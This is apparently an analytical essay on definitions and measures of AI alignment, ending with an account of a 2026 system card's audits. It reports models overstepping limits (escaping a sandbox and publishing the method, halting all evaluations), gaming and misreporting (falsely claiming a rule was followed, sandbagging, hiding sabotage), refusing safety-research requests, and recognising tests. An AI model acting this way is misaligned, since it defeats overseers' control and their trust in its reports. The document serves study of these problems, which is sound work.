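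Their main example of a conflict is work that reduces hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. This work helps with task reliability, and it helps with social judiciousness because fewer people will repeat the model's mistakes. But it also makes the model more competent, which someone who fears a takeover may not want without specific countermeasures.

Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it, raises the same issue. A model that knows its training data ended last year can warn a user that its news is out of date. But a model that knows when people are testing it can "sandbag", or deliberately do badly so that they underestimate its abilities. It could also plan better ways to evade its monitors.

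Training a model to produce acceptable reasoning can also backfire. The model may learn to hide its intent, so that it stops writing down anything objectionable but keeps behaving the same way. This would look like an improvement to users, but it would remove a warning sign for people watching for an AI takeover.

Jha and colleagues trace some of these conflicts to a difference between "positive" alignment, having the properties we want, and "negative" alignment, lacking the ones we don't. The two can be logically equivalent, since "if it does something, we want it" means the same as "if we don't want something, it doesn't do it". But in practice, testers can check whether a model solves a set of mathematics problems, while they can't list every way it might go wrong. Jha and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which made up more false statements than the earlier GPT-4.5 on a test about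 people. A developer who looked only at mathematics scores would miss such a decline.

These examples show that conflicts are possible, but not how large or common they are. Jha and colleagues list two of them as questions for future research: how often reducing hallucinations improves abilities that help a model scheme, and whether situational awareness goes with more sandbagging. The conflict is also indirect, because they define takeover avoidance by what a system optimises for, and a model can make fewer false statements without acquiring a worse aim. But greater reliability would make the model more dangerous if its aim were already bad. So a developer could improve a model's reliability without making it less aligned in the takeover sense, and still make a takeover more likely.

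Jha and colleagues respond to the objection that the three ideals mostly support one another. They agree that some projects serve all three. Removing harmful material from the training data may help prevent both takeover and social harm without making the model much less useful, and evaluation by outsiders can help in a similar way. But they say evaluations differ so much that an official might order the wrong one. They also think that anyone who claims the ideals broadly agree has to argue for it, and they have found no such argument in the published literature.

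This reply only partly succeeds. The objection is that the ideals rarely conflict, so a few examples of conflict can't refute it. Somebody would have to count how often they conflict, and nobody seems to have done so. The official's mistake is a different problem, but it shows that the ambiguity of "alignment" can be expensive even if the ideals never conflict, because ordering the wrong test still wastes money.

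Jha and colleagues are more convincing when they say the dispute isn't only about values. Almost nobody wants AI systems to take over, so researchers who give the danger low priority mostly do so because they find it implausible. Evidence about what AI systems can and will do might change their minds, but a better statement of moral principles wouldn't.

### Solving the problem for superintelligence

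Carlsmith's definition of success covers only the danger of AI takeover. An AI "goes rogue" if it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown, lying about its abilities or escaping the computers that contain it. A loss of control happens when people can't correct this behavior and rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet.

By "superintelligent", he means vastly better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task. People have solved the alignment problem, in his sense, if they achieve four things:

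- They avoid a loss of control.
- They gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, such as cures for diseases.
- They build superintelligent AI agents.
- They become able to draw safely on these agents' main beneficial abilities, getting the performance the agents would give if they were trying their best.

Carlsmith defines failure as a loss of control, which people can prevent without solving the problem. They might "avoid" the problem by never building superintelligent agents, or "handle" it by building them but using them only for a few safe tasks, such as mathematics. Either way, they might still get most of the benefits through narrower AI systems or enhanced human minds. If they don't, Carlsmith calls the result a "costly non-failure" and would accept it if necessary.

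This definition describes something that people achieve and doesn't specify the AI's motives. Christiano's assistant has to be on its operator's side, whereas Carlsmith would allow a system whose values differ from ours, as long as people could safely get its help. He doesn't require "complete alignment", where an AI fully shares the values we would endorse after ideal reflection. One argument for that stricter standard is that a superintelligence would pursue its goals without limit or correction, so any error in them would ruin the future. Carlsmith replies that people may be able to restrict what the system can do, give it firm rules such as "don't lie", and keep the ability to shut it down. None of this is certain to work on a superintelligence, but if it does, the AI's values don't have to match ours nearly as precisely.

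He leaves out several other things people might expect from a solution. It doesn't have to last, so a developer could solve the problem when another company's rogue AI was already loose, and lose control to that AI a month later. Nor does a solution have to work for still more powerful systems, or be cheap enough for the developer to keep up with reckless competitors. The AI's benefits have to be available but don't have to reach anyone, so a dictator could own an AI that could cure cancer and use it mainly for repression.

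Carlsmith's definition of "rogue" excludes other dangers. If a cult builds an AI to destroy the world and the AI does so, it hasn't gone rogue, because it did what its designers intended. He also doesn't count it as a loss of control if people voluntarily hand over their companies, courts and armies to AI systems, though he agrees this could turn out badly. With evident discomfort, he sets aside whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. If they do, he thinks many methods for controlling them may be seriously wrong.

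Carlsmith chose this narrow definition partly to keep to the technical side of the problem. People with very different values could also mostly agree on it, since hardly anyone would approve of AI systems seizing power by force or deceit. But "solved" is a misleading word for a result that might not last a month, and Carlsmith admits that it sounds strange to solve a problem and then fail at it later. He replies that people who had solved it would have safe, superintelligent help with whatever remained, including designing the next systems. This is a good reason to want that help, but it would belong to whoever solved the problem first, and the definition doesn't require them to share it.

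## Formal measures of how aligned a system is

Under most definitions of "aligned", a system either is aligned or isn't. Some researchers have instead tried to quantify alignment, to show how far a system falls short of its target or which of two systems comes closer. They first have to define the target mathematically.

### Regret within a tolerance

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, start with a human who has a reward function, a rule that scores every situation a robot can get into. She may know this rule explicitly or only be able to say which of two outcomes she prefers. The robot has a policy π, its rule for choosing actions. Its policy is ε-value aligned if, in every state s,

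V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε.

Here V*(s) is the highest expected reward that any policy could achieve from s onwards, and V^π(s) is the expected reward of the robot's own policy. The difference is the regret, and ε is the most regret the human will tolerate. An ε of 0 requires exact alignment.

A hypothetical courier robot can take 10 minutes and break a vase, or take 14 minutes and break nothing. Its owner loses 1 point for each minute it takes.

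| Route | Minutes | Vases broken | Score if a vase costs 20 | Score if a vase costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1 | −30 | −13 |
| Slow | 14 | 0 | −14 | −14 |

A robot that considers only time takes the fast route and breaks a vase. If one owner values a vase at 20 minutes, the robot's regret is −14 − (−30) = 16. If another values it at 3 minutes, the fast route is better and the regret is 0. With a tolerance of 5, the robot is aligned with the second owner but not the first, although it does the same thing for both. Calculating its regret therefore requires knowing how many minutes a vase is worth to the owner.

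The regret also depends on the unit. If the owner counted seconds instead of minutes and rescaled the value of the vase to match, the regret of 16 would become 960. A developer who reports a small ε therefore has to state its unit.

The words "in every state" make the definition strict. If a vase stands in the way on only one day in a hundred, the robot's average regret is 0.16, but the tolerance applies to its regret on that day, which is still 16. This is a good rule for rare disasters, but it requires a complete description of the possible states, which nobody has for a general-purpose chatbot. Testers could at best estimate the chatbot's regret on a sample of conversations.

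### A driving test for robots

Brown and colleagues wanted a short exam, like a driving test, that a human could give to any robot. For example, the owner of a courier robot could ask whether it would rather take a route that is four minutes longer or break a vase. If the robot always acts on a fixed trade-off between minutes and vases, the owner can tell from its answer which route it will take.

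In one simulated world, a robot gains 50 points for reaching a green square and loses 1 for each white square and 50 for each blue one. Two questions are enough to verify the alignment of any rational robot there: does it prefer finishing to wandering over more white squares, and does it prefer white squares to blue ones?

Watching what the robot does is less conclusive, because a courier that took the slow route today may have chosen at random and may take the fast one tomorrow. Brown and colleagues show that testers can't verify exact alignment if they can only ask which action the robot would take in a given state.

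Their proofs assume that the robot acts rationally on its own reward function, and that this function combines the same features as the human's, such as minutes and vases. The exam also works only if the robot answers truthfully, so a robot that knew which answers the owner wanted could pass and then break the vase.

Brown and colleagues also tried a driving simulation in which the program had to infer the human's reward from her preferences between pairs of routes. With a simulated human, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, the test was 72% accurate. The 72% figure is a better guide to practice, though driving in a simulator is far simpler than most of what people ask a language model to do.

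### When the machine doesn't know the reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which a robot helps a person without knowing at first what she wants. Both act in the same world and receive her reward, but only she knows what that reward is. The robot starts with a prior, which is a probability for each reward function she might have, and updates it by watching her. If she makes coffee every morning, the robot should learn to help her get coffee, not to get coffee for itself.

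Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, calls machines designed on this principle "provably beneficial". A robot that is uncertain about what its owner wants has a reason to ask her questions. It also has a reason to let her switch it off, because her reaching for the switch is evidence that it is doing something she doesn't want.

The courier robot doesn't need a separate rule about being careful or asking permission. If it gives a 90% chance that the loss from the vase is 3 minutes and a 10% chance that it is 20, the expected loss is 4.7 minutes. That is more than the four minutes the fast route would save, so it takes the slow route and scores −14. If it asks first, it can take the fast route nine times in ten and average −13.1. Asking is worthwhile as long as the question takes less than 0.9 minutes of the owner's time.

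The game also gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.51 to her and a staple 0.49. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that took this as a sign of what she likes would probably make 90 more, for a total value of 46.9. If she instead makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot learns that she values the two kinds about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51.

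The guarantee is that if both players follow the best pair of policies, no other pair would give the human more reward on average, where the average is taken over the prior. If the courier's prior assigns zero probability to a vase being worth more than 3 points, nothing the owner does can raise that probability. The courier will break a 20-point vase with complete confidence and will have no reason to ask first.

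Choosing the best pair of policies also assumes that the human and the robot coordinate perfectly. Making one of each item is a useful signal only if the robot interprets it as a signal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what the robot should believe after an action depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. Real owners don't agree on such a policy with their robots in advance. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made these games much faster to solve and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational, but the robot still needs some model of how her behaviour relates to her wishes.

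That model can be wrong in ways that more observation won't correct. If the owner walks quickly past a vase because she hasn't noticed it, the robot may conclude that she doesn't care about vases. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* analyses such mistakes, in which the robot infers a badly wrong reward because it ignores how a person pictures the situation. If the robot has several owners, some may also act strategically to mislead it, as Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) note in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*.

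An assistance game is a design for a robot and doesn't by itself measure how aligned the robot is. Calculating the robot's regret still requires knowing the reward it is trying to learn.

### Unhackable proxies

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy measure to become less reliable once people try to increase it. For example, some universities have rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective. Similarly, a robot vacuum that is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt can earn the most reward by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again.

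Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe from this. Let J be the total reward that a policy can expect. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if a robot could switch from one policy, π, to another, π′, and raise its proxy score while lowering its true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

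In one example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse set of cleaned rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

Unhackable proxies become much rarer when the robot can choose at random. For example, the courier could have a third route that takes 40 minutes and breaks nothing. The true penalty for breaking a vase is 20, but the proxy's penalty is only 5.

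| Policy | True score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Slow route | −14 | −14 |
| Fast route | −30 | −15 |
| 40-minute route | −40 | −40 |
| Coin toss between the slow and 40-minute routes | −27 | −27 |

The two scores put the three routes in the same order, so the proxy is unhackable for a robot that must pick one of them. But the coin toss has a higher true score than the fast route and a lower proxy score. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every random mixture of actions is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. The expected reward of a mixture is an average, so mixtures fill the gaps between policies, and any difference in how the two rewards weigh outcomes will reverse the order of some pair of policies. Considering only policies with nearly the best proxy score doesn't remove the problem.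 With a finite list of policies, however, there is always at least one nontrivial unhackable pair of rewards.

A proxy counts as hackable if a change for the worse is possible, even if it is unlikely. The proxy in the table is hackable, but a robot that fully optimised it would take the slow route and have no regret. A proxy that gave every route the same score would be unhackable, but the robot might then take the 40-minute route and have a regret of 26. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that neither being unhackable nor being ε-value aligned implies the other.

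They have good reason to be so strict, because developers can't assume that training will reach the best policy. It may stop at a worse one. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), offer a less demanding definition based on a reference policy, meaning some existing way of doing the job. The proxy must correlate with the true reward when the robot follows that policy, and reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the reference policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves, under its assumptions, that its method of correcting a proxy can rule out such a loss.

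This is a more practical standard, but the result depends on the reference. Suppose the owner's previous courier never broke anything and took 14 minutes on half his deliveries and 40 on the rest, for an average score of −27. On his deliveries, minutes matched the true score perfectly. A robot that optimises minutes scores −30, which is worse, so it counts as reward hacking. If the courier had taken 40 minutes on nine deliveries in ten and 14 on the rest, his average would have been −37.4, and the robot could break a vase on every delivery without counting as reward hacking.

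### Norms and values

The measures so far assume that a system is aligned with a person if it satisfies her preferences as fully as possible, an assumption that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) states and criticises. In *Value alignment* (2021), Sierra, Osman and colleagues ask instead how well a norm, a rule that governs behaviour, serves a particular value such as equality.

They describe the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one to another. A norm changes where the actions lead. For each value, a person has a number between −1 and 1 for every possible step, which is positive if the step leads to a state she prefers with respect to that value. The alignment of the norm with the value is the average of these numbers:

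alignment = (sum of the preferences over all steps of all paths) ÷ (total number of steps).

Sierra and colleagues use the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. They get 6 each if both cooperate and 3 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the other player gets 9. The researchers compare no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a graduated tax that takes 5 from a gain of 9, 3 from a gain of 6 and nothing from smaller gains.

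If both players cooperate in the first round and only the first player cooperates in the second, they end up with 6 and 15 without tax, a gap of 60% of the larger total. The flat tax leaves them with 4 and 10, also a 60% gap, and the graduated tax leaves them with 3 and 7, a 57% gap. Over the two steps, the alignment with equality is −0.30 with no tax or the flat tax, and about −0.29 with the graduated tax. All three values are negative because the players started out equal.

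In simulations of 20,000 ten-round games, the graduated tax was best for somebody who cared only about this gap, as long as at least one player always made the same choice. When both players chose at random, the norms tied. Sierra and colleagues also tried other preferences that people might call "equality". For somebody who wanted a smaller gap only if his own gains didn't fall, the norms usually did equally well. For somebody who only wanted more for himself, having no tax was never worse than the alternatives.

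The example also shows a risk of measuring only one value. Nobody receives the tax, so the norm most aligned with equality makes both players poorer. Sierra and colleagues allow people to combine several values but leave open how to weigh them.

Computing the number requires already knowing the possible states, how the norm changes each action, and how strongly the person prefers one state to another. Determining those preferences is most of the problem, and Sierra and colleagues largely leave it to future work. They also treat every step as equally likely, although people obey some rules more than others. Still, *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* singles out their proposal because other work often uses such scores without defining them mathematically. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) restates the measure in the mathematical framework used for reinforcement learning, which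 brings it closer to how developers train AI systems.

### Distance in a conceptual space

In *How to measure value alignment in AI* (2023), the philosopher Martin Peterson and the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometric approach. They represent values and norms as regions in a space where similar cases lie close together. Researchers can build such a space by asking people how similar pairs of cases are, then positioning the cases to fit the answers. In Peterson's earlier work, each moral principle has a paradigm case, which is a clear example of where it applies. The principle governs the cases that lie closer to its paradigm than to any other. Under this approach, a machine is better aligned the more closely its arrangement of cases matches people's.

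In a one-dimensional example, a care robot has to decide whether to respect its owner's privacy or call for help, and each case falls on a scale from 0 to 10. For most people, the paradigm of privacy is an owner who won't say what she had for lunch, at 1. The paradigm of calling for help is an owner with chest pain who insists she is fine, at 9. The boundary between the two responses is halfway between these paradigms, at 5. If the robot has the same paradigm of privacy but its paradigm of calling for help is a brief dizzy spell, at 5, its boundary is at 3. The robot and the people then disagree about the cases between 3 and 5, a fifth of the scale.

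This measure requires people's similarity judgements, an agreed set of paradigm cases, and a way to find out how the machine arranges the same cases, but nobody has to assign a value to privacy. Stuff (2025), which presents another measure of misalignment, points out that surveys can supply the human judgements, but its method also assumes that people can compare what humans want with what an AI wants.

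Similarity is also a risky guide to morality, because an operation with the patient's consent and one without it may be alike in almost every other respect. People would have to judge how similar the cases are morally, which already requires much of the judgement the measure is supposed to test. The distance also doesn't reflect how much is at stake, since the disputed fifth of the scale might contain only minor embarrassments or might include a death.

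### Agreement between people and machines

Some recent proposals measure alignment across many people and tasks at once. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, a 2025 position paper by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, argues that no system trained on human feedback can simultaneously represent diverse values to within ε, remain practical to compute, and withstand attacks and changed conditions to within δ.

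*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats alignment as agreement. There are M tasks and N agents, some human and some artificial. Each task has an objective that scores every possible state from 0 to 1. The agents exchange messages and update their estimates of the score. They agree if, for every task and every pair of agents, the two estimates differ by at most ε with a probability greater than 1 − δ. For example, if ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, an AI courier and its owner agree when their estimates of how well a delivery will go are within 0.1 of each other more than 95% of the time.

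Unlike an assistance game, this framework doesn't require the agents to start with the same prior. But it does require that they already have objectives and can score any state they are given. The agents can also agree on estimates that are wrong. If the owner and the robot both wrongly believe the hallway is empty, their estimates agree perfectly, but the vase in it still breaks.

Nayebi proves that, in the worst case, the agents must exchange a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

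M N² log(1/ε),

however rational they are and however fast they compute. With ten agents instead of two, this bound is 25 times higher, and with a hundred tasks instead of one, it is a hundred times higher. He concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that developers should look for a small set of values that people can agree on. The advice is sensible, but the bound supports a weaker conclusion. The cost rises only in proportion to the number of tasks, so it becomes exponential only if the number of tasks does. Developers already train models on trillions of words, and a large number of bits isn't necessarily out of reach.

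For agents with limited computing power, the time his protocol needs can grow exponentially with the number of possible states. In one of his examples, two agents have a single task, the same prior and a very loose tolerance of one half, and they must also be hard to tell apart from perfect reasoners. The estimated number of steps has about 19 trillion digits. That rules out the protocol when agents must meet this last requirement, but two agents could perhaps reach agreement in some simpler way.

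Nayebi also claims that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" when there are many possible states. The proof for agents with limited computing power constructs a case in which two agents' beliefs differ only slightly, and shows that they need a great many samples to detect the difference. If they disagreed only about a vase that stands in the hallway one day in a million, they would need about a million samples. "Inevitable" is too strong for a result about specially constructed cases and one family of protocols. But the result supports his practical advice to concentrate tests on the situations where a mistake would do the most damage instead of spreading them evenly.

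## What laboratories' alignment tests count

AI companies test alignment by putting a model into many situations and recording how often and how badly it misbehaves. They do this because they can't calculate a chatbot's regret, which would require a reward function that nobody can write down. Their list of misbehaviours in effect defines "aligned".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview contains a long list of this kind. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic released this one in April 2026 but gave the model only to selected partners, largely because it was so good at hacking.

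### The behaviours on the list

The main test, an "automated behavioral audit", scores a model on several dozen kinds of behaviour. The table groups many of them by who would have the most reason to complain.

| Who could complain | What counts against the model |
|---|---|
| The user | Deception, flattery, encouraging delusions, leaving out important facts, ignoring explicit limits, needless refusals |
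| Other people | Helping with fraud, explosives or cyberattacks, repeating government propaganda, taking reckless actions with lasting side effects |
| The developer | Resisting shutdown, undermining safeguards, leaking information to expose wrongdoing |
| The testers | Reasoning that is unreadable or doesn't fit the model's visible answers, inconsistent behaviour |

The chatbot that wrote fraudulent letters to pensioners would do badly on this audit, although it did what its user wanted. The version that refused every request would also lose points. The list therefore combines several of Gabriel's targets, including instructions, interests and moral values. Some of the choices are debatable. For example, leaking documents counts as misbehaviour even if the wrongdoing is real, but someone who thinks a good assistant should report crimes would count it as good behaviour.

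Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview against its "constitution", a document that describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Testers picked 40 areas where the document's guidance differs from ordinary good behaviour, and ran about 25 conversations on each. A grader scored the conversations on 15 qualities, from −3 for a clear violation to +3 for full agreement. Mythos Preview scored higher than all the earlier models in the test on eight of the qualities and roughly tied with the best of them on the other seven.

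This test meets Großmann's demand that people fix the target before they look at the results. It also found opposite faults in the same model. In some of its worst conversations, Mythos Preview refused harmless requests, such as writing marketing copy for a legitimate financial product. In others it yielded too easily, for example when a tester kept asking whether its values were really its own. Training against one fault could make the other worse.

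### How one model tests another

AI models run most of the audit. The audit starts from about 1,150 descriptions of situations, most of them written by hand. For each one, an investigator model plays the user, invents any documents or tool results the situation requires, and tries to draw out bad behaviour. It can rewind the conversation and try again, or insert made-up earlier replies from the tested model. Some sessions use real software on an isolated computer. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores each behaviour out of 10.

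Anthropic ran the whole set twice, once with a version of Claude Opus 4.6 as investigator and judge and once with Mythos Preview itself, for a total of about 2,300 investigations per tested model. A model may favour itself when it marks its own work, so the company checked for this bias. Both sets of scores led to the same conclusions about which models were better. In a separate experiment, judges scored transcripts that they were told came either from Claude or from a rival company's model. An earlier version of Mythos Preview, acting as a judge, favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's by less than 0.1 points out of 10.

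These checks are reassuring about favouritism but not about shared blind spots. If two Claude models miss the same kind of manipulation, they will agree and both be wrong. A smaller comparison helps with this by using judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It ran 362 investigations per model with Petri, a public version of the audit. An early version of Mythos Preview ranked at or near the top on the safety measures.

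On the full audit, successful misuse was less than half as common with the final model as with Opus 4.6, with no increase in needless refusals. Behaviours related to deception also fell by more than half. In another test, the model took destructive shortcuts 0.3% of the time when tempted to do so under time pressure and with nobody to ask for guidance.

Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview is its best-aligned model "by essentially all available measures", but there are some exceptions. The model fully or partly refused 18% of requests for help with AI safety research, up from 12% for Opus 4.6. Andon Labs, an outside testing company, had an early version run a simulated vending-machine business against older Claude models. It was more aggressive than the older models, and at one point it made a competitor dependent on it for supplies and threatened to cut off those supplies to dictate prices.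 Whether this counts as misaligned depends on what the model is supposed to be aligned with, since it had been instructed to maximise profits and told that only the most profitable businesses would survive.

### Why the best-aligned model can be the most dangerous

In the same chapter of the system card, Anthropic says that Mythos Preview probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company has released. It explains this by comparing the model to an experienced mountain guide. She is more careful than a novice, but her clients may be in greater danger because they hire her for harder climbs and follow her to more remote places.

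The two claims are compatible because the first is about the model's average behavior in a given situation, while the second is about expected harm. Expected harm also depends on how much damage a failure does and how often people put the model in situations where it can fail. Some invented figures show how much the two can differ.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per day | 100,000 | 300,000 |
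| Reckless acts per 100,000 tasks | 4 | 1 |
| Reckless acts per day | 4 | 3 |
| Hours of work lost per reckless act | 2 | 50 |
| Expected loss per day | 8 hours | 150 hours |

Although the newer model is four times as careful, it does almost 19 times as much damage. Both the higher severity and the wider use are plausible for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff gave it more access to their systems and checked on it less often because it was more reliable.

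They then saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher wanted a single evaluation stopped, and the model stopped all similar evaluations across the company, despite instructions to be careful. In another, testers asked the model to try to get out of a closed computer and report back. It did, then published details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic is fairly confident that in these cases the model was trying to finish its task by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal.

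A customer choosing between two models for the same narrow job mainly needs the first claim, but a company deciding whether to release a model, or how much access to give it, needs the second. "Best aligned" is therefore a poor argument for release, and Anthropic doesn't use it as one. Anthropic urged its partners not to use the model where a reckless act could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

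The company rated the overall risk from misaligned models as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Later in 2026, it raised the rating to "low". A reader can't tell from these ratings alone whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold, or whether the models were behaving worse, could do more damage or were being given more work.

The audit's averages, like average regret, can also hide rare disasters. A model that scores 1 in 1,149 of the 1,150 situations and 10 in the other averages about 1.01, so it looks much better aligned than a model that scores a mildly bad 2 in all of them.

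### What the first check missed

Before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic held it back for 24 hours of alignment testing, which it had not done with any earlier model. Teams ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They repeated the behavioural audit on a larger scale, replayed a week of real requests from the company's programmers, and had security specialists try to persuade the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. They found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

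The most worrying behaviours appeared only after the test, when staff used the model and monitors reviewed what it did. Anthropic gives several reasons why the test missed them. The worst behaviours were rare and came up in long working sessions, and very long sessions are hard to simulate with an investigator model. Only a small group had access during the test, so the model was used for fewer kinds of work than it was later. With a day to finish, testers concentrated on the most blatant failures.

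Rarity alone could explain much of this. Earlier versions did something they appeared to recognise as forbidden, and then tried to hide it, in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions. If the rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, a sample of 2,300 ordinary sessions would have about a 2% chance of including at least one case. The audit has a better chance because its investigators search for misbehaviour, but they search for kinds that somebody has already thought of.

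Longer tests would help find failures that short ones may miss. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that some behaviours appear only over time, when a model has long-term goals, conflicting instructions or repeated contact with the same user. For example, a failure that regularly happens on the second day of a project may never appear in a thousand short conversations.

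Anthropic has since added test sessions that continue from real ones in which Opus 4.6 or an early Mythos Preview misbehaved. These are more realistic, but they favour a model that fails in new ways, because nobody has yet collected sessions that show those failures. The company acknowledges this bias and doubts that it affected the results much.

### When the model recognises a test

A model could get excellent scores even if it behaves well only in situations that look like tests. Some models write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. Others may detect this without writing it down, so Anthropic also used a tool that turns the network's internal activity into English phrases, such as one describing the conversation as a simulated safety evaluation. These phrases are interpretations and may be wrong. A second, cruder detector agreed with them only weakly.

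The company's main finding is that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts. This figure depends heavily on what counts as a transcript. After setting aside sessions that openly mentioned testing, the researchers found signs of awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, with another 9.4% unclear. They found unspoken awareness in about 29% of separate conversations, which seems to be the source of the published figure. Each investigation can include dozens of conversations, and more than half of the investigations contained some unspoken awareness.

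In real coding sessions, the tool found such signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns. But everyday programming is much less dramatic than the audit, where a user may turn out to be buying uranium. Anthropic notes that some real situations might look like tests too.

To find out whether this awareness changes behaviour, the researchers weakened the internal signals associated with tests and reran a version of the audit on an early Mythos Preview. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately. Most of the increase was in helping people with misuse, while deception, resistance to shutdown and the pursuit of power changed little. Even then, the model misbehaved less than the older models Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

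That last comparison makes Mythos Preview look better than it should, because the older models ran without the intervention. Similar experiments had increased misbehaviour in earlier Claude models, so a fair comparison would weaken the signals in all the models. The experiment does suggest that Mythos Preview would behave somewhat worse than its published scores indicate if it never suspected a test.

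Großmann cites more direct evidence from Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who trained models on texts describing how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. Descriptions of tests are common on the internet, so a developer could raise its safety scores this way without intending to. This is one reason Anthropic keeps its test scenarios private.

Outside testers gave early versions of Mythos Preview chances to sabotage AI safety research and found no unprompted sabotage. But when they asked Mythos Preview to tell real sessions from test sessions, it was right 74% to 78% of the time, depending on the test. They therefore advised readers to interpret the absence of sabotage cautiously.

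### Whether training removed the behaviour or the signs

Anthropic says that it adjusted the training several times with the incidents in mind, and the final model then did much better on tests for similar incidents. Soares suspects that training removed only the signs of strategic misbehaviour. Scores on tests of this kind can't show whether he is right, because they would improve either way.

Some of the outside testers' results fit his suspicion. The testers placed each model partway through a session in which it had apparently already begun to undermine safety research, and watched whether it continued.

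| Model | Continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 12% |
| Mythos Preview, second version tested | 7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% |

When Mythos Preview did continue the sabotage, its output conflicted with its written reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. Soares would predict roughly this pattern, in which a model misbehaves less often but hides it more when it does. The testers add that the situation they tested may never come up in practice, because the model would have to start the sabotage first. Anthropic was disappointed by the result and considers it a narrow weakness.

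The written reasoning is also less reliable than it used to be. A training error gave Mythos Preview and other recent models some incentive to write their reasoning in particular ways. In a small number of training sessions, the model's internal activity suggested that it was working out how a grader would mark its work, although its written reasoning never mentioned one. In one of these sessions, apparently with the grader in mind, it broke a rule about how to do a task and added a label claiming that it had followed the rule.

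But the example also counts against Soares, because the researchers found the sign by looking inside the network. If training removes a warning from the text but leaves it in the internal activity, developers lose one source of information and still have another. They will lose that one too if they also train the model to make its internal activity look innocent.

Anthropic's monitors found clear attempts to cover up misbehaviour in fewer than one in a million coding sessions with the earlier versions, and none with the final one. This is good news, but by the same arithmetic as for the dosing helper, the monitors would have to review about three million sessions without finding a case before Anthropic could be confident that the final model's rate is below one in a million.

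Signs can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic searched 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for deliberate sandbagging, and a researcher read the 20 most suspicious. In four of them, the model had found a way to cheat and chose a worse score for ethical reasons. In one, it considered several answers obtained by cheating and picked a less accurate one because a perfect score would look suspicious. The model deliberately accepted a lower score in both kinds of case, so only its reasoning distinguishes honesty from concealment, and Soares trusts that kind of evidence least.

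The company also warns that without further progress its methods "could easily be inadequate" to prevent catastrophic misbehaviour by much more advanced systems. Soares's conclusion is similar, though he would not have called the model well aligned.

### What a sharper definition of honesty changes

What a test counts depends heavily on definitions, even within a single item on the list. The MASK benchmark, for example, compares what a model says under pressure with the model's own beliefs rather than with the facts.

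Suppose two models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions under pressure. Model A has the right belief about 90 of them and lies 30% of the time. Model B has the right belief about 60 and lies 10% of the time. If each model lies equally often about its right and wrong beliefs, A makes 63 true statements by reporting right beliefs and 3 by lying about wrong ones, or 66 in total. B makes 54 true statements by reporting right beliefs and 4 by lying about wrong ones, or 58 in total. A benchmark that checked statements only against the facts would rank A as more honest, even though it lies three times as often.

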